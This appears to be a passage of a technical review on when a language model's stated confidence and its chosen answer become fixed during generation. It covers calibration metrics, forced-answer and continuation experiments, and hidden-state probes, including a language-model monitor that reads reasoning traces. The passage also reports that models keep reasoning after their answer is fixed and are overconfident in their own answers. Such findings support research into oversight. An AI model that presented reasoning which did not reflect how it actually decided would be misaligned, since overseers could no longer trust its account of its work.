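# Where in a Generated Answer a Language Model's Self-Knowledge Becomes Reliable

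## Positions in an answer and how self-knowledge is scored

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. A self-report is any statement a model makes about itself, such as how sure it is of an answer or how it arrived at one. Some self-reports are accurate and others are nearly worthless, partly because of where they appear in the output. A confidence percentage written before the model has worked on a problem is based on different information from one written after the answer. Most research on this concerns confidence in factual, mathematical and multiple-choice answers, because these can be marked right or wrong. The evidence about what happens inside models comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, and most of those are smaller than the best current systems.

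### How a model writes

Language models generate text in pieces called tokens. Phuong and Hutter (2022) explain in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* that common words such as "is" often have their own token, while other words are split into segments such as "pre" or "cious". Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 201,088, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

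To choose the next token, the model turns every token so far into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from other positions in the text, and then a small network transforms each position's vector separately. The vector at one token position and one layer is called a hidden state. In gpt-oss-120b, each hidden state has 2,880 numbers and there are 36 layers, so a 500-token answer produces 18,000 hidden states. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The program takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

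The token probability is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 therefore has a probability of about 0.68.

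Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the algorithm that Phuong and Hutter write out, the model sets its attention score for every later token to minus infinity, which gives that token a weight of zero. The hidden states at positions 1 to *t* therefore depend only on tokens 1 to *t*, and later text never changes them. A self-report can rest only on the text already there and on what the model computed while processing that text. If the model has to state its confidence before its answer, it has no written answer to judge.

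A model therefore also produces exactly the same hidden states when it reads a text as when it wrote it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* when they pasted a model's earlier answer back into a prompt. The tokens themselves don't show whether the model wrote them, so chat systems add special markers to show who wrote each message.

### Six positions in one answer

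A model might be asked, "A film starts at 9:40 and ends at 11:15. How many minutes does it last?" It might first write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought: "9:40 to 10:40 is 60 minutes. 10:40 to 11:15 is 35 minutes. 60 + 35 = 95." Then it writes "Answer: 95", a line break, and "Confidence: 90%".

| Position | In the example | What the model can draw on there |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | the last token before the model starts writing | the question |
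| Inside the reasoning trace | for instance, after "is 60 minutes." | the question and the first step |
| The answer's first token | "95", or "9" if the vocabulary splits numbers | the question and the whole trace |
| Post-answer token | the line break after "95" | the question, the trace and the finished answer |
| Confidence field | the number after "Confidence:" | all of that, plus the request for a confidence |
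| A later turn | the reply to "Are you sure?" | the conversation as the system passes it on, plus whatever the user has added |

The state at the end of the question is the first that can draw on the whole question, and the model produces the next token directly from it, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) points out. In general, each token comes from the state one position before it. For example, the model chooses "95" at the colon after "Answer", so Kumaran and colleagues treat that colon as a position separate from the answer's own tokens.

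The post-answer token, a line break, matters because it comes before the prompt's request for a confidence, so nothing the model computes there can be a response to that request. This would not be true if the prompt announced the confidence question at the start.

In the later turn, the model may have less information than at the earlier positions. OpenAI tells developers to remove the reasoning traces of past turns from a continuing conversation with the gpt-oss models. If the next message asks how the model got 95, it has only the question and the number in its context and has to work out the rest again.

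The commitment point is the earliest position in the generated text after which the model's preferred answer no longer changes. Some researchers look for it by cutting the trace short and making the model answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of each candidate answer's possible wordings from a given point in the text. Other researchers train probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the coming answer from the model's hidden states.

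### Two different probabilities

Verbal confidence is confidence that a model states in words or numbers. The same words, "70% sure", can answer two questions, and Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write them as two conditional probabilities:

- before the reasoning: P(correct | question)
- after the answer: P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

Pre-answer confidence estimates how often the model would get a question right over many attempts, while post-answer confidence estimates whether one particular answer is right. Suppose the model gets the film question right on 7 of 10 attempts. Before it starts answering, its confidence should be 0.7 on all ten, including the three that will go wrong. Afterwards, its confidence should be near zero for an attempt whose trace contains the error "10:40 to 11:15 is 75 minutes".

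*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measured both before there were reasoning models. P(IK), for "I know", came from a classifier that saw the question without any proposed answer. The paper defined its true value as the share of the model's sampled answers that were correct. P(True) was the probability the model gave that a specific proposed answer was right. The paper described P(True) as a question about the world and P(IK) as a question about the model, but cautioned that the classifier might just learn how hard a question is in general.

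This affects how to read comparisons between positions. Scoring a pre-answer report against a single attempt penalizes the report for chance variation that the model could not have predicted.

### Three scores

Let *p*ᵢ be the confidence stated for answer *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is calibrated when, of all the answers that receive confidence *p*, a share *p* are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts the answers into *M* bins by stated confidence and, in each bin *B*ₘ, compares the average confidence with the share of right answers:

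$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. With ties counted as half a win:

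$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

Here *p*⁺ is the confidence on the right answer and *p*⁻ the confidence on the wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Model B assigns 0.9 to its six right answers and 0.7 to its four wrong ones.

| | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
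|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.34 | 0.202 | 1 |

All of A's answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. Each of the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. B's ECE is 0.6 × |1 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.7| = 0.34, and its Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.202. Its AUROC is 1 because the right answer has the higher confidence in every pair.

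A has a perfect ECE and B has a poor one, but only B's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Discarding B's answers with confidence below 0.8 leaves only the six right ones. B's confidence is also easy to correct, since replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.7 with 0 reduces its Brier score to zero. No threshold or relabelling can separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because A gives every answer the same confidence.

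*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) regards AUROC as less useful than calibration in deployment, because a model can raise all its confidences by the same amount without changing its AUROC. A user who sees B's "70%" next to an answer will not guess that such answers are always wrong. Discrimination is still more useful for comparing positions, since a developer who has some answers marked right or wrong can correct the confidence scale later.

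The Brier score depends on both properties. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The score equals the calibration term minus the resolution term plus the uncertainty term. Resolution is how much accuracy varies between the confidence levels a model uses, and uncertainty is accuracy times error rate. The sum is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for A and 0.202 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.202 for B. Because uncertainty depends only on accuracy, Brier scores from easy and hard question sets are not comparable. A model that always gives its true accuracy as its confidence gets 0.25 when half its answers are right and under 0.05 when 95% are.

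Some real models resemble Model A. Finlay and colleagues used a simplified version of an earlier method to train a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence before thinking, then tested it on mathematics problems. Its ECE of 0.023 was among the best in their comparison, but its AUROC was 0.508. The model was right 82.8% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.143. Giving a confidence of 0.828 for every answer would have produced a Brier score of 0.142.

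ECE also depends on how the experimenter draws the bins, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers in each, while Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, used ten bins of equal width.

### Why more text cannot hurt an ideal reporter

Imagine a reporter that always states the true probability of success given everything it has seen so far. If that probability is *q* and the reporter states *p*, its expected Brier score is

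$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The best choice is *p* = *q*, which leaves *q*(1 − *q*). For the question that the model solves in 7 of 10 attempts, this is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 before the model answers.

Then the reporter reads the reasoning and the answer. If it can identify exactly which attempts failed, it assigns 1 to the seven correct attempts and 0 to the three failures, and its score is 0. If it can only partly separate them, its expected score is between 0 and 0.21. For example, suppose five attempts have clean reasoning and are all right, while the other five contain a muddled step and only two of them are right. The reporter assigns 1 to the clean attempts and 0.4 to the muddled ones, so its expected score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12. If the text doesn't help, the reporter keeps assigning 0.7 and its expected score stays at 0.21. In each case the updated probabilities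 still average 0.7, and the expected score falls by their variance. A variance cannot be negative, so the expected score never rises.

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that extra information never worsens an ideal reporter's expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which a reporter gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. The expected score stays the same only when the extra information leaves the forecast unchanged. An ideal reporter's AUROC cannot fall either, because the true probability gives the best ranking that the available information allows. ECE does not measure the benefit of extra information, because over many questions the ideal reporter has an ECE of zero at every position, however much it has seen.

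The result holds only on average. If a muddled attempt happens to be right, lowering the confidence from 0.7 to 0.4 makes the score worse. The result also requires that all the information available at the earlier position is still available at the later one. This is true within one uninterrupted answer, where attention reaches back over the whole text, but it can fail in a later turn if the system has deleted the trace.

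When both conditions hold, a report that gets worse at a later position shows a fault in the reporter, not a lack of information. Real models may have such faults. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) extends the principle to predictors with limited computing power, provided they can ignore what they are given. A language model may not be able to ignore a confident but mistaken paragraph it has just written. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) documents roughly this kind of fault. For one group of wrong answers, models gave confidence close to zero when the user had supplied the answer and up to 60% when it was presented as their own.

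In theory, self-knowledge can decline between two positions, but clear cases are hard to find. Kale reports a possible case in Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose AUROC on logic questions fell from 0.77 before answering to 0.70 after, but the spreads across repeated runs overlap and its ECE improved.

### Being fixed is different from being right

The commitment point marks when an answer stops changing, not whether it is correct, and a model can keep giving a wrong answer when asked again. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) collected 81 wrong trivia answers that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, had kept after one request to answer again. Further requests, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of them. Neither starting a fresh chat nor offering the option to abstain corrected any. When the user stated the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the phrasing.

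Stability under questioning is therefore poor evidence that an answer is true, at least for answers that have already survived one challenge. Abstention was somewhat informative. When given the option, the model abstained on 94% of the persistent errors, but also on 62% of the answers that had stayed right.

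## Finding where the answer becomes fixed by interrupting the model

A finished response doesn't show where the model committed to its answer, so researchers interrupt the model partway through its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and called it early answering. They truncated each reasoning trace after each sentence in turn, asked the model to answer from the truncated trace, and counted how often that answer matched the one it gave after the whole trace. The reasoning often changed the answer on some tasks and almost never on others.

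After cutting the trace, later studies use one of three methods. Some score the possible answers without having the model write one. Some make the model answer immediately (forced answering). Others let the model continue from the cut several times and compare the answers it reaches (free continuation). Estimates of where the answer becomes fixed can differ between methods by most of the trace's length, so a claim that a model "had its answer a quarter of the way through" means little unless the method is also given.

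### Scoring the possible answers at every token

Very simple tasks allow the most exact measurement. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". Two variants changed the wording of the template or the answer words, and another task asked whether one sum was larger than another.

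At each token before the verdict, the experiment measured how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other:

$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text up to } t) - \log P(\text{no} \mid \text{text up to } t)$$

Each *P* is the total probability of the listed wordings of that answer. A positive δ means that yes is more probable than no. At δ = 2, yes has 88% of the two answers' combined probability.

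The commitment point is the earliest token where the favourite is the answer the model eventually gives, the margin |δ| is at least 2, and the favourite does not change again before the verdict. The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment point to the verdict. Suppose δ is −1, 3, −2.5, 1, 2.4, 5 and 8 at the first seven tokens, and the eighth token is the verdict, "yes". The margin is large enough at the second token, but the favourite changes at the third. At the fourth, yes is the favourite, but the margin is too small. The commitment point is therefore the fifth token, and the lead is three tokens.

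Qwen3-4B's average lead was 17 to 20 tokens on the three versions of the even-or-odd task and 31 on the comparison task, in answers that took 37 to 54 tokens to reach the verdict. The median on the even-or-odd versions was only 9 or 10, so a minority of long leads pulled the average up. In a rerun with stricter templates, the average fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens on the even-or-odd versions and 13.7 on the comparison task. The model writes "even" or "odd" on the line just above the verdict, so a lead of about four tokens could be little more than the distance between that word and "yes". The comparison result is better evidence of a preference forming well before the answer appears.

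Wrong answers also became fixed early. The model got 10 of the 64 comparison questions wrong, and 8 of those answers had a commitment point, on average 18.6 tokens before the verdict. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The study scored every multiple-choice option at each quarter of the trace. In 33.8% of the wrong answers, the wrong option already had the highest score by the midpoint and kept it.

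The definition can only be applied in hindsight, because the favourite could flip again at any point before the answer arrives. On the even-or-odd versions, it flipped between two and seven times per answer on average. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* also tested a real-time rule that stops once the margin reaches 2 and the favourite has been the same for the last three tokens. The favourite at the stopping point matched the final answer 51% to 52% of the time on the even-or-odd versions, which is about chance, and 95% of the time on the comparison task. Rules tuned on other examples of each task reached 89% to 100%, but they also required the model to be a set distance through the template, so they don't help with free-form reasoning.

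The score also depends on the list of wordings. When the experimenters scored the bare answer word instead of the full answer line, the favourite changed at up to 11% of positions. δ only compares the two answers, so one of them comes out as the favourite even where the model was about to write something else. The method suits questions with a short list of possible answers and is hard to apply to open mathematics problems.

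### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Forced answering works for any question with a short answer. The experimenter cuts the trace, closes the reasoning block, adds an opening such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and lets the model complete the sentence. For the film that runs from 9:40 to 11:15, a model cut off after "9:40 to 10:40 is 60 minutes" might answer 60, but if cut off two sentences later it would answer 95.

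Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, repeated this after every sentence. If $A_i$ is the forced answer after sentence *i*, and $A_0$ is the answer with no reasoning at all, the last change is at

$$t^* = \max\{\,i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\,\}$$

They report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed at all in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote about 760 more reasoning tokens after the last change. Both averages hide large differences between tasks:

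| Task for Qwen3-4B | Forced answer never changed | Changes per trace | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 59% | 3.6 | 555 |
| Numeric answer | 19% | 7.2 | 847 |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 0.9 | 148 |
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 0.2 | 647 |

These figures are unsmoothed and average about 550 tokens. The figure of 760 fits the smoothed results, which count a new answer only once it has lasted for several sentences. Smoothing makes sense because forced answers often flip and then flip straight back, two or three times per trace on the multiple-choice and numeric questions. But it also discards genuine changes in the last few sentences, because too few sentences follow them. The token counts appear to leave out traces whose answer never changed. If they included those traces, nearly all the reasoning in the tool task would come after the commitment point,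 but Datta and colleagues put the share at 41%.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the point differently. They recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in its forced answer after each sentence and took the sentence with the largest single rise:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

If confidence after each of the first five sentences is 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.91 and 0.93, the boundary is the fourth sentence, where confidence rises by 0.81. Real traces often had a single large rise like this one. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

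The formula allows the answer to change after the boundary, so stability there is an empirical finding, whereas Datta and colleagues make it part of their definition. The paper that uses this formula also defines $p_i$ inconsistently. Its main text uses the probability of the most likely next token, whatever answer that token begins, while its appendix uses the probability of the final answer's first token. Under the main-text definition, the largest rise could reflect confidence in a different answer. However, confidence stayed high after the boundary on every trace, and in a check on gpt-oss-20b, forcing the model to answer at the boundary always produced its final answer.

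The position of the boundary depended mostly on the model family. Across four sets of mathematics, logic and science questions, gemma-4-26B-A4B-it reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. In many traces, the model held other answers with some confidence before the boundary and later dropped them. On one mathematics set, gpt-oss-20b's traces with such a guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces without one. Sentence openings such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so a sentence that sounds like doubt is weak evidence of whether the answer is still open, at least in these models.

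The figures are similar for a newer and somewhat stronger model. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) forced an answer from Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 reasoning tokens and looked for the point after which every forced answer matched the final one. On average, 54% of the reasoning came after that point on a set of hard problems, and 64% on a broader set. In half the traces, the answer was fixed within the first 36% of the reasoning.

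### Which questions and which corruptions

Scalena and colleagues' averages exclude every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. In Datta and colleagues' data on multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B's forced answer never changed from its no-reasoning answer in 59% of traces, and many of those answers must have been correct. Including those correct ones would pull the average boundary earlier, possibly by a lot, because their commitment point would be at zero.

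Scalena and colleagues also required confidence in the correct answer to rise by at least 0.5 over the trace. This almost guarantees that the traces they kept end in a right answer, so their study cannot show whether wrong answers have a similar boundary. The requirement also guarantees a large rise somewhere in each trace, but it does not explain why the rise is so sudden, which is the more interesting result.

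One experiment tested whether reasoning after the boundary matters, using gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. It shifted a random share of the numbers in the traces by up to five in either direction and then forced the model to answer.

| Numbers changed | Answer survived, corruption before the boundary | Answer survived, corruption after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
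| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later reasoning has little or no effect on the answer, but their comparison is uneven. In the "before" test, they kept only the text up to the boundary, so the model had only damaged reasoning to work from. In the "after" test, they kept the whole trace, including the intact part where the answer had formed, so a model could pass by copying the answer from that part. A fairer version would damage the early part and leave the later part in place, to see whether the later checking repairs the answer.

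The test shows that the model uses the later text to some extent, since 28% of the answers changed when half of the later numbers were changed. Scalena and colleagues warn that the later reasoning might also serve other purposes, such as adjusting the model's confidence. This matters for self-reports because a model could gain information about its answer without changing the answer.

### Letting the model carry on

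In free continuation, the experimenter cuts the trace, lets the model continue from the cut several times without forcing an immediate answer, and compares the final answers. The continuations have to involve random sampling. If the model always chose its most probable token in the original trace and the continuations, each continuation would reproduce the rest of the trace word for word, and the answers would agree wherever the cut was made.

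Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, ran eight continuations from every tenth of the trace and measured the share that reached the right answer:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathbf{1}[\text{continuation } i \text{ from token } k \text{ is right}]$$

The commitment point was the earliest cut where at least six of the eight answers were right, or seven for models with thinking mode off. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the average commitment point ranged from 25% of the way through the trace for Qwen3-32B with thinking on to 48% for Qwen3-8B with thinking off.

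They also forced an answer at the same cuts. After 10% of the trace, Qwen3-32B with thinking on met the six-out-of-eight standard on 70% of problems, but its forced answer was right on only 34%. The gap was wider for gpt-oss-120b, where 92% of continuations were right but only 22% of forced answers were. The gap shrank with later cuts, and for the thinking models it was about five points or less by 70% of the trace.

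Wang and Zhu work through two of the failures in Qwen3-32B at the 10% mark. All eight continuations were right in both.

- The problem was 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50. The forced answer was 50, and forcing kept producing it until 80% of the trace.
- With *f*(*x*) = 2^*x*, the problem asked for the square root of *f*(*f*(*f*(*f*(1)))), which is 256. The forced answer was 4, an intermediate value. It is *f*(*f*(1)), the result after two of the four steps, although the paper labels it *f*(1).

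Forcing failed on 208 problems where continuation worked. The abstract reports this as 42% of the cases where continuation worked, but 208 is 42% of all 500 problems. If continuation worked on 70% of the 500, or 350, forcing failed on about 59% of those.

The title's claim is that models "know the answer before they can say it", and Wang and Zhu support it with an inequality:

$$R_k - F_k \le d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P_{\text{free}}, P_{\text{forced}})$$

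Here $F_k$ is the accuracy of forced answers, and the right-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two procedures give to any set of outcomes. The correct answers form one such set, so the gap in accuracy cannot exceed the distance. A gap of 54 points therefore means that the procedures differ by at least 0.54. This would also hold for a model that had no information about the answer at the cut and worked it out afterwards, because a continuation gets thousands more tokens of reasoning while a forced answer gets almost none.

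Several of Wang and Zhu's own checks suggest that the early continuations succeed mostly because the model solves the problem again from scratch. On MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-32B could solve at all, continuations from the 10% mark were right 89.0% of the time, while a majority vote over eight fresh solutions, generated without any of the original trace, was right on 87.6%. The continuations averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 that remained in the original traces, so the model was redoing nearly all the work. On a smaller set of problems, replacing 30% of the prefix with random tokens lowered the success rate only from 97.5% to 94.8%. The model hardly needing the prefix would explain this at least as well as Wang and Zhu's interpretation, which is that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state.

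An answer can therefore be recoverable after 10% of a trace even if the model has not yet decided on it. Later cuts give better evidence that the model has settled on an answer. Continuing from the halfway point, Qwen3-32B was right 94.0% of the time on the same mathematics problems. On graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 78.3% with no trace to 87.1% from the halfway point. These continuations clearly use part of the trace's content. The gain over fresh attempts would be a better way to tell when the model commits to an answer than the raw success rate.

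The definition also considers only right answers, so a model that settles on a wrong one never counts as committed. It uses the earliest cut that reaches the threshold, even if the success rate falls later. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 81% at the halfway point to 68% at the 90% mark.

### When stopping and continuing give different answers

Forced answering makes the model answer at a point where it would normally have kept reasoning, and the result can depend on how the experimenter asks. In a check on 100 problems, Wang and Zhu tried five different openings for the forced answer at the 10% mark, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to 41% depending on the opening.

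Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, showed that an answer forced partway through reasoning can differ greatly from the one the model reaches if it continues. They inserted a false correction with a wrong value into the reasoning of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, at 90 points where it already had the right answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were right only 32.2% of the time and usually repeated the wrong value. When the model continued reasoning instead, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false correction.

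When forced to answer early, the model no longer gave its earlier answer, but this barely affected its final answer. The forced answer seems to have matched whatever the text had most recently proposed. Many of the brief flips that Datta and colleagues smoothed away may have the same cause. If interrupted just after a number appears in its reasoning, the model may repeat that number, even though it would drop it a sentence later.

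Zhou and colleagues therefore define two probabilities at every point *t* in the trace. $\pi_t$ is the probability that an answer forced at *t* is right, and $\Phi_t$ is the probability that the final answer will be right if the model continues. Stopping at *t* improves accuracy only when $\pi_t$ is larger than $\Phi_t$. For example, two traces can each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, while their forced answers are right 75% and 25% of the time. Stopping helps with the first and hurts with the second, but a forecast of the final answer alone can't distinguish them. The two probabilities are equal at the end of the trace, so $\Phi_t - \pi_t$ is how much the forced answer's accuracy is expected to change between *t* and the end.

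They estimated this difference at 379 points where the same model's forced answer was right, using four continuations from each point. Letting the model continue lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 points, and most of the losses came from a few problems. On school and competition mathematics, this small model usually keeps a right answer once it has appeared.

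Stopping when an answer merely looks settled is less safe, because some of these answers are wrong and further reasoning would have corrected them. Lorup tested a rule that stops the model once three forced answers in a row agree, and it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points. *VERS* (2026) required four agreeing answers in a row, taken at paragraph breaks, on 387 questions. Returning the settled answer at that point gave 39.5% accuracy, 13.7 points below letting the model finish. Ending the reasoning at the same point and letting the model write its answer in its own way gave 49.4%. So about ten of the lost points came from how the answer was extracted, and only about four from stopping early.

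*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between available and stable answers, which helps in interpreting such results. An answer is available if the model can give it when asked, and stable if it stays correct at every later check. The study also excludes responses that resume the calculation when the prompt asks for an answer, because the model would then be briefly continuing its work instead of being forced to answer.

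A confidence statement elicited part-way through the reasoning has the same ambiguity, because it may describe the forced answer or the one the model would eventually reach. Probes that predict the coming answer from hidden states don't interrupt the model, but Scalena and colleagues trained theirs on labels from forced answers, so those probes have the same limits as forcing an answer.

### Models that do not write from left to right

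A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over many steps, so it can settle on an answer at the end of the text before it has filled in the reasoning in front of it. At each step it predicts every masked position, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, followed the predictions of LLaDA-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Among runs that ended correctly, the right answer had appeared by the halfway step in 97% when the model chose at random which positions to mask again, and in 24% when it masked its least confident predictions. The conditions also differed in block size, since the model filled all 256 positions together in the random condition and worked through blocks of 32 in the other. Li and colleagues recorded only when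 the right answer first appeared, so their figures don't show when it became fixed.

Other studies disagree about whether the answer or the reasoning settles first. *Thinking Diffusion* (2026) found that diffusion models for images and text, when given few steps and little space, produced the final answer before the seventh step in over 30% of cases and filled in a rationale afterwards. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) found that when the prompt asked text models to put the answer first, the simpler reasoning tokens still settled before the answer did. The order probably depends on the decoding schedule and on how hard the answer is compared with the reasoning steps. It can also affect accuracy. In *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026), all three models tested were more accurate when the answer's position was held back than when a position in the reasoning was. However, the format reserved a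 marked place for the answer, which itself encouraged the models to fill it early.

### What each method counts as commitment

| Method | What counts as commitment | Can the answer change afterwards? | Can a wrong answer count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring answers at every token (*When Does a Language Model Commit?*) | The earliest token where the eventual answer leads by a set margin and keeps the lead | No | Yes |
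| Forced answering, last change (Datta and colleagues) | The last sentence at which the forced answer changes | No, apart from brief flips if smoothed | Yes |
| Forced answering, largest rise (Scalena and colleagues) | The sentence with the largest rise in confidence | Yes in principle, rarely in practice | Hardly ever, because of how they selected traces |
| Forced answering at intervals (Lorup) | The point after which every forced answer equals the final one | Only between checks | Yes |
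| Forced answering, repeated agreement (*VERS*) | Four forced answers in a row that agree | Yes | Yes |
| Free continuation (Wang and Zhu) | The earliest tenth of the trace from which at least six or seven of eight continuations are right | Yes | No |
| Predictions of a diffusion model (Li and colleagues) | The first step at which the predicted answer is right | Yes | No |

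## Reading the answer from hidden states before it is written

Interrupting a model changes the text it is working from, and a forced answer may repeat whatever the reasoning trace mentioned last. Researchers can instead track the answer through the model's hidden states without interrupting it. The oldest methods follow one token through the model's layers. Newer ones train a probe to predict, at every point in the reasoning, which answer the model will give (other probes predict whether the answer will be correct). Some of these answer probes can predict the answer before the reasoning begins, while others can't until just before the model writes it.

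### One token, layer by layer

A model normally converts only its last layer's hidden state into token probabilities. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the same conversion to earlier layers. If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $N$ is the model's final normalization step and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces a score for every token, the lens computes

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,N(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

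where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the film example, a researcher could apply the lens at the colon after "Answer" and look for the layer from which "95" stays on top.

The method assumes that every layer encodes information in the same way as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seemed to work, its output was hard to interpret, because different layers may represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

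$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,N(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\bigr)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to bring $p_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction, while the model itself stays unchanged. The corrected predictions tend to move smoothly toward the final one from layer to layer.

Confident Adaptive Language Modeling (CALM), a method from 2022, used the same idea to save computation. After each layer, it checks how confident the prediction is, for instance by measuring the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Once the confidence passes a threshold, the model writes the token without running the remaining layers. This reduces the computation per token but doesn't shorten the text.

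A lens may fail to find an answer in a model's hidden states simply because it uses the wrong output layer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* applied a newer lens to Olmo-3-7B, a small open-weight model, just before the model wrote a carried digit in an addition. The lens came from the base model, the version before instruction training. The digit's median rank among all tokens was 49,591 with the fully trained model's output layer and 2 with the base model's.

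These lenses also mostly show the next token the model will write. That is useful at the colon after "Answer", where the next token begins the answer, but in the middle of a trace it may be a word like "minutes" or "so", which doesn't reveal the answer.

### Predicting the final choice from the trace so far

A probe can look for the final answer even when the next token is something else. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried this on two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b. Their questions had four options each. Some came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a test that covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. The others came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At each point in a trace, they predicted the model's eventual choice in three ways:

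- An attention probe used the hidden states up to that point.
- Forced answering compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D.
- A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option it leaned toward, or "N/A" if it showed no lean.

An ordinary linear probe, which looks at one token's hidden state, barely worked. Its average accuracy on DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces was 31.9%, where guessing gives about 25%. The attention probe reached 88.0% because it can combine all the tokens so far. In its simplest form it computes

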